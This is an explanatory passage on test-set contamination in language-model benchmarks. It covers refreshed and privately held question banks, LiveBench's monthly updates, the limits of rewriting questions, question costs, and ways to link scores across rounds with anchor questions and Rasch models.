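A new exam can still contain old questions. An examiner short of time may change the numbers in last year's question or adapt a textbook exercise, and some licensing exams draw their questions from a fixed bank. The question asking how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 could appear in next year's mock exam with a list from 35 to 110, and a model that remembered the old solution would have an advantage.

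The Gaokao is better protected than most exams. According to Lei and colleagues, its writers spend two months in a sealed environment each year and produce about 490 new questions. Mock and local exams, the main sources for C-Eval, have no such system. Lei and colleagues gathered 25 million exam questions to train WQX and had 17.5 million left after removing duplicates. Many of the duplicates probably came from the same exam appearing on several websites rather than from examiners reusing questions. In either case, a recent date on a web page is weak evidence that the questions on it are new.

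*C2LEVA* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running new material through Llama 3 8B before using it, and discarding anything the Min-K% method flags as suspiciously predictable. This may not remove much, since Samuel and colleagues found that Min-K% could not distinguish test sets a model had trained on from others. Other models may also have trained on text that Llama 3 8B did not.

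Questions about facts are harder to refresh than other questions. *LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) built reading tests from research papers, news articles and software manuals that were at most a week old. A reading test can use any new passage, because the answer depends on the passage. Most MMLU questions ask about settled knowledge, such as the fact that muscle is not a connective tissue. A new question about such knowledge has to test a fact that textbooks already contain, so its writer can only ask about it in an unfamiliar way.

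### Drawing a new sample for each round

*CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that tests Chinese models on 31 tasks. For each round of its leaderboard, the platform draws a unique test set from 9 million items. These were made from 370,000 items by changing the instructions or making small changes to the wording, which gives about 24 versions of each. About two thirds of the data came from existing datasets, so a model could have trained on earlier versions of most of the questions in a unique test set.

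Testing on samples saves computing time. The samples are large enough to give any two models at least a 70% chance of being ranked in the right order, but models with close scores could still be ranked in the wrong order.

C2LEVA, the successor to CLEVA, relies less on old data. Its 16,115 items in English and Chinese come mostly from newly collected text and from programs that generate reasoning problems by rule. These programs can produce so many different problems that they will almost never repeat one, but they work only for tasks that follow rules. Li, Wong and colleagues also encrypt the released files and watermark some items, though their experiments showed that current watermarking methods have limits.

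### How rankings from a private bank differ from C-Eval's

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark they previously called LLMEval-3, which has a bank of 220,000 questions in Chinese. They collected 78,009 of these from Chinese university exams and derived the rest from those, for example by turning a four-option question into four fill-in-the-blank ones. Each run uses 1,000 questions, about 100 in each of ten disciplines, and GPT-4o marks the answers from 0 to 3.

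They compared the resulting ranking of six models with rankings from C-Eval and AGIEval. They also tested models' memory by asking them to fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions from each source.

| Model | Rank, private bank | Rank, C-Eval | Rank, AGIEval | C-Eval questions completed | Private questions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 136 | 80 |
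| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 2 | 117 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 72 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 6 | 6 | 62 | 48 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 45 | 75 |

Four of the 15 possible pairs of models rank in a different order on C-Eval than on the private bank, and two do on AGIEval. Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute the differences to contamination. They report a rank correlation of 0.66 between C-Eval and the private bank, with a *p*-value of 0.16, but six models are too few to show whether the rankings differ by more than chance. The top three models on the private bank were within 1.5 points of one another, so small changes in score could reorder them. The tests also measure somewhat different things, since C-Eval questions are answered with a letter and many in the private bank need a written answer.

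As evidence for contamination, the paper notes that C-Eval ranks Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao two places higher than the private bank does, and says that these two models completed the most questions. The table does not support this. DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao and had the largest gap between C-Eval and the private bank, yet C-Eval ranks it two places lower than the private bank does.

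The memory test is more useful because it has a baseline. Models completed an average of 8.2% of the private questions, which they had presumably not seen, and 10.9% of the C-Eval questions. Most of the C-Eval completions could therefore be guesses. The other 2.7 points may come from memory, but that is not the severe contamination that Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe.

The full question bank has since been released so that others can reproduce the work. Samples from it are now no better protected from contamination than a public test, unless they contain only questions added after the release.

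### LiveBench's monthly updates

LiveBench has about 1,000 questions on mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many use recent material, such as mathematics competitions or newly published articles. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. The whole test would then change roughly every six months. They publish new questions a month after adding them, so about a sixth are private at any time. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record scores, describes the same schedule and counts 58 models on the leaderboard.

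Even on this schedule, a model can train on part of the test. If its training data ended three months before it took the test, about a third of the questions would already have been public when the data ended. The share falls to zero if the gap is longer than about five months, but it rises if the developer keeps adding data until shortly before release.

White and colleagues describe the benchmark as "contamination-limited", which is more accurate than "contamination-free". Some tasks also use new versions of familiar puzzles, and a model trained on thousands of such puzzles keeps that advantage when the questions change.

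### How well rewriting works

Rewriting existing questions avoids the need to find new material. Zhao and colleagues reworded questions and shuffled options for MMLU-CF, and other researchers have used similar changes to check whether models have memorized questions. A refreshed test has to meet a stricter standard than these checks, because its scores should match those a model would have earned without contamination.

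Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting questions on ten models and five benchmarks, including MMLU. They argue that matching the overall score is not enough, because a model could get the same score by answering different questions correctly. So they compared results question by question, with two measures:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M, D),\, R(M, D^S)\big)$$

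$$\text{Resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M, D^S),\, R(M^D, D^S)\big)$$

*M* is a clean model and *M*ᴰ is the same model after training on the original benchmark *D*. *D*ˢ is the rewritten benchmark, *R* lists which questions a model answers correctly, and *H* is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Fidelity is high if a clean model gets the same questions right before and after rewriting. Resistance is high if training on the original questions changes few of the model's results on the rewritten ones.

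The researchers contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes.

| Change to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Options shuffled | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
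| Translated into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| New question analysing related concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Mild contamination changed the result on 11.8% of MMLU questions without rewriting. After the six combined changes, which include rewording, extra context and additional wrong options, it changed 9.9%, so rewriting removed only about a sixth of the effect. Synonyms and translation into Chinese removed almost none of it. Across the five benchmarks, no method that tried to preserve the meaning was significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged.

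Writing a new question on a related subject worked much better against memorization, but it mostly produced a different test. If a model scored 65% on two unrelated sets of questions, its results would still match on about 55% of them by chance, and a fidelity of 0.655 is not far above that. The high resistance could also arise because a model finds the new questions easy and gets most of them right with or without contamination.

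Fidelity only indirectly measures whether a question has kept its meaning. Shuffling the options does not change a question's meaning, but it changed whether clean models correctly answered nearly a fifth of MMLU questions. Models give unstable answers when their confidence is low, so even a perfect rewrite could not reach a fidelity of 1.

But some rewrites changed the meaning. "At what age can you vote?" became a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. A question about the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide became a request to compare that reaction with others of the same type.

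Sun and colleagues chose models in which three contamination detectors had found no contamination. Such detectors can miss light contamination, but that would not explain why rewriting the questions reduced the effect of the added training so little.

### The cost of writing and checking

Copying existing questions is cheap. Annotators were paid at most 50,000 yuan in total to collect nearly 12,000 questions for CMMLU. Original questions can cost far more. Sun and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 expert-written questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. At that rate, replacing MMLU's test split once would cost about $3.8 million. Questions at MMLU's level should be cheaper to write than graduate-level science questions, but replacing them every six months would mean paying for a new set twice a year.

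Automation makes it cheaper to replace questions. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds recent images and writes questions about them. The system produced about 5,900 questions, and each update took one to two hours and cost about $30. In a manual check, 96% of the answers were correct. If that rate holds throughout, about 230 questions have a wrong answer, and each update adds new errors that someone has to find. Checking an answer against an image is also easier than checking one about law or medicine, which may require an expert.

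Replacing questions also means retesting the models. LiveBench limits itself to 40 to 50 models so that each can be tested on about 200 new questions a month. A program can mark the resulting answers, up to 10,000 a month, whereas teachers had to mark the Gaokao essays.

### Why scores from different rounds are hard to compare

If one model scores 80% in March and another scores 78% in September, the second may be worse or its questions may have been harder. LiveBench's schedule makes harder questions more likely because it replaces the easiest tasks, which lowers scores even if the models stay the same.

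A model's scores on random samples of questions from one bank differ only by sampling error, which is about one percentage point for a model scoring 90% on 1,000 questions. Scores on new exams can differ much more. In Lei and colleagues' results, Mixtral scored 102 points higher on National Paper A than on the New Curriculum paper, while WQX scored 6.5 points lower, so subtracting a fixed number of points could not convert scores on one paper to scores on the other.

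Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six models on the old and new versions of their benchmark. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both, with a correlation of 0.83 between the overall rankings. The correlation was 0.43 for results on individual tasks, so the update did not preserve the models' particular strengths and weaknesses.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues try to make scores comparable by dividing them by the score of a strong reference model:

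$$R = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Dividing a model's score by a reference model's score helps adjust for question difficulty if both models answer the same questions. In the published results, however, every score is divided by the same number, 93.67. This leaves the ranking unchanged and does not correct for a model drawing harder questions.

### Linking rounds with anchor questions

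Exam boards often solve this problem by repeating some questions, called anchors, in more than one round. Suppose model A takes round one and scores 80% on the new questions and 76% on the anchors. Model B takes round two and scores 78% on its new questions and 80% on the same anchors. B scored four points higher than A on the anchors but two points lower on the new questions, so round two's new questions were probably about six points harder. On round one's scale, B's score would be about 84%.

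The adjustment is only as precise as the anchor scores. With 200 anchors, the standard error of the four-point difference could be as large as four points, and with 2,000 it would be about 1.3.

The anchors also have to stay unseen, which becomes harder with each use. If the benchmark's makers publish them after the first round, later models can train on them. Even if they stay private, the companies that run commercial models receive them again in every round.

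Leaked anchors can distort adjusted scores as well as scores on the anchors themselves. Suppose B was no better than A but had memorised a sixth of the anchors. It would score 80% on them instead of 76%, and the adjustment would count the extra four points as ability. B's adjusted score would be 84% when it should be 80%. If the benchmark's makers used B to estimate the difficulty of round two, they would also overestimate the scores of every other model in that round.

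Benchmark maintainers can limit the damage from leaked anchor questions by using each anchor in only two consecutive rounds and comparing distant rounds through the ones between. Errors then accumulate with each link. If each link has an independent standard error of 1.3 points, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 3.9 points. Maintainers can also look for models that do unusually well on the anchors compared with the new questions, much as testers compare scores on public and private splits.

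More elaborate methods estimate the difficulty of each question. The Rasch model, which exam researchers use for people, gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

where θ is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If the anchors have the same difficulty in both rounds, they put all the abilities on one scale. But Lei and colleagues found that this formula fitted language models' Gaokao results worse than simply predicting the average score for every question. They based the difficulties largely on human judgement, so difficulties estimated from models' own answers might fit better.

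A benchmark's makers can estimate how much harder new questions are, without reusing old ones, by running the same models on each set. White and colleagues do this for LiveBench, testing the models on its leaderboard with each month's new questions. If the older models' scores fall by five points, the new questions are probably about five points harder for models like them. This works best with downloadable models, because companies withdraw or update the ones they host. Testers can run a downloaded model in every later round without it learning any of the questions.
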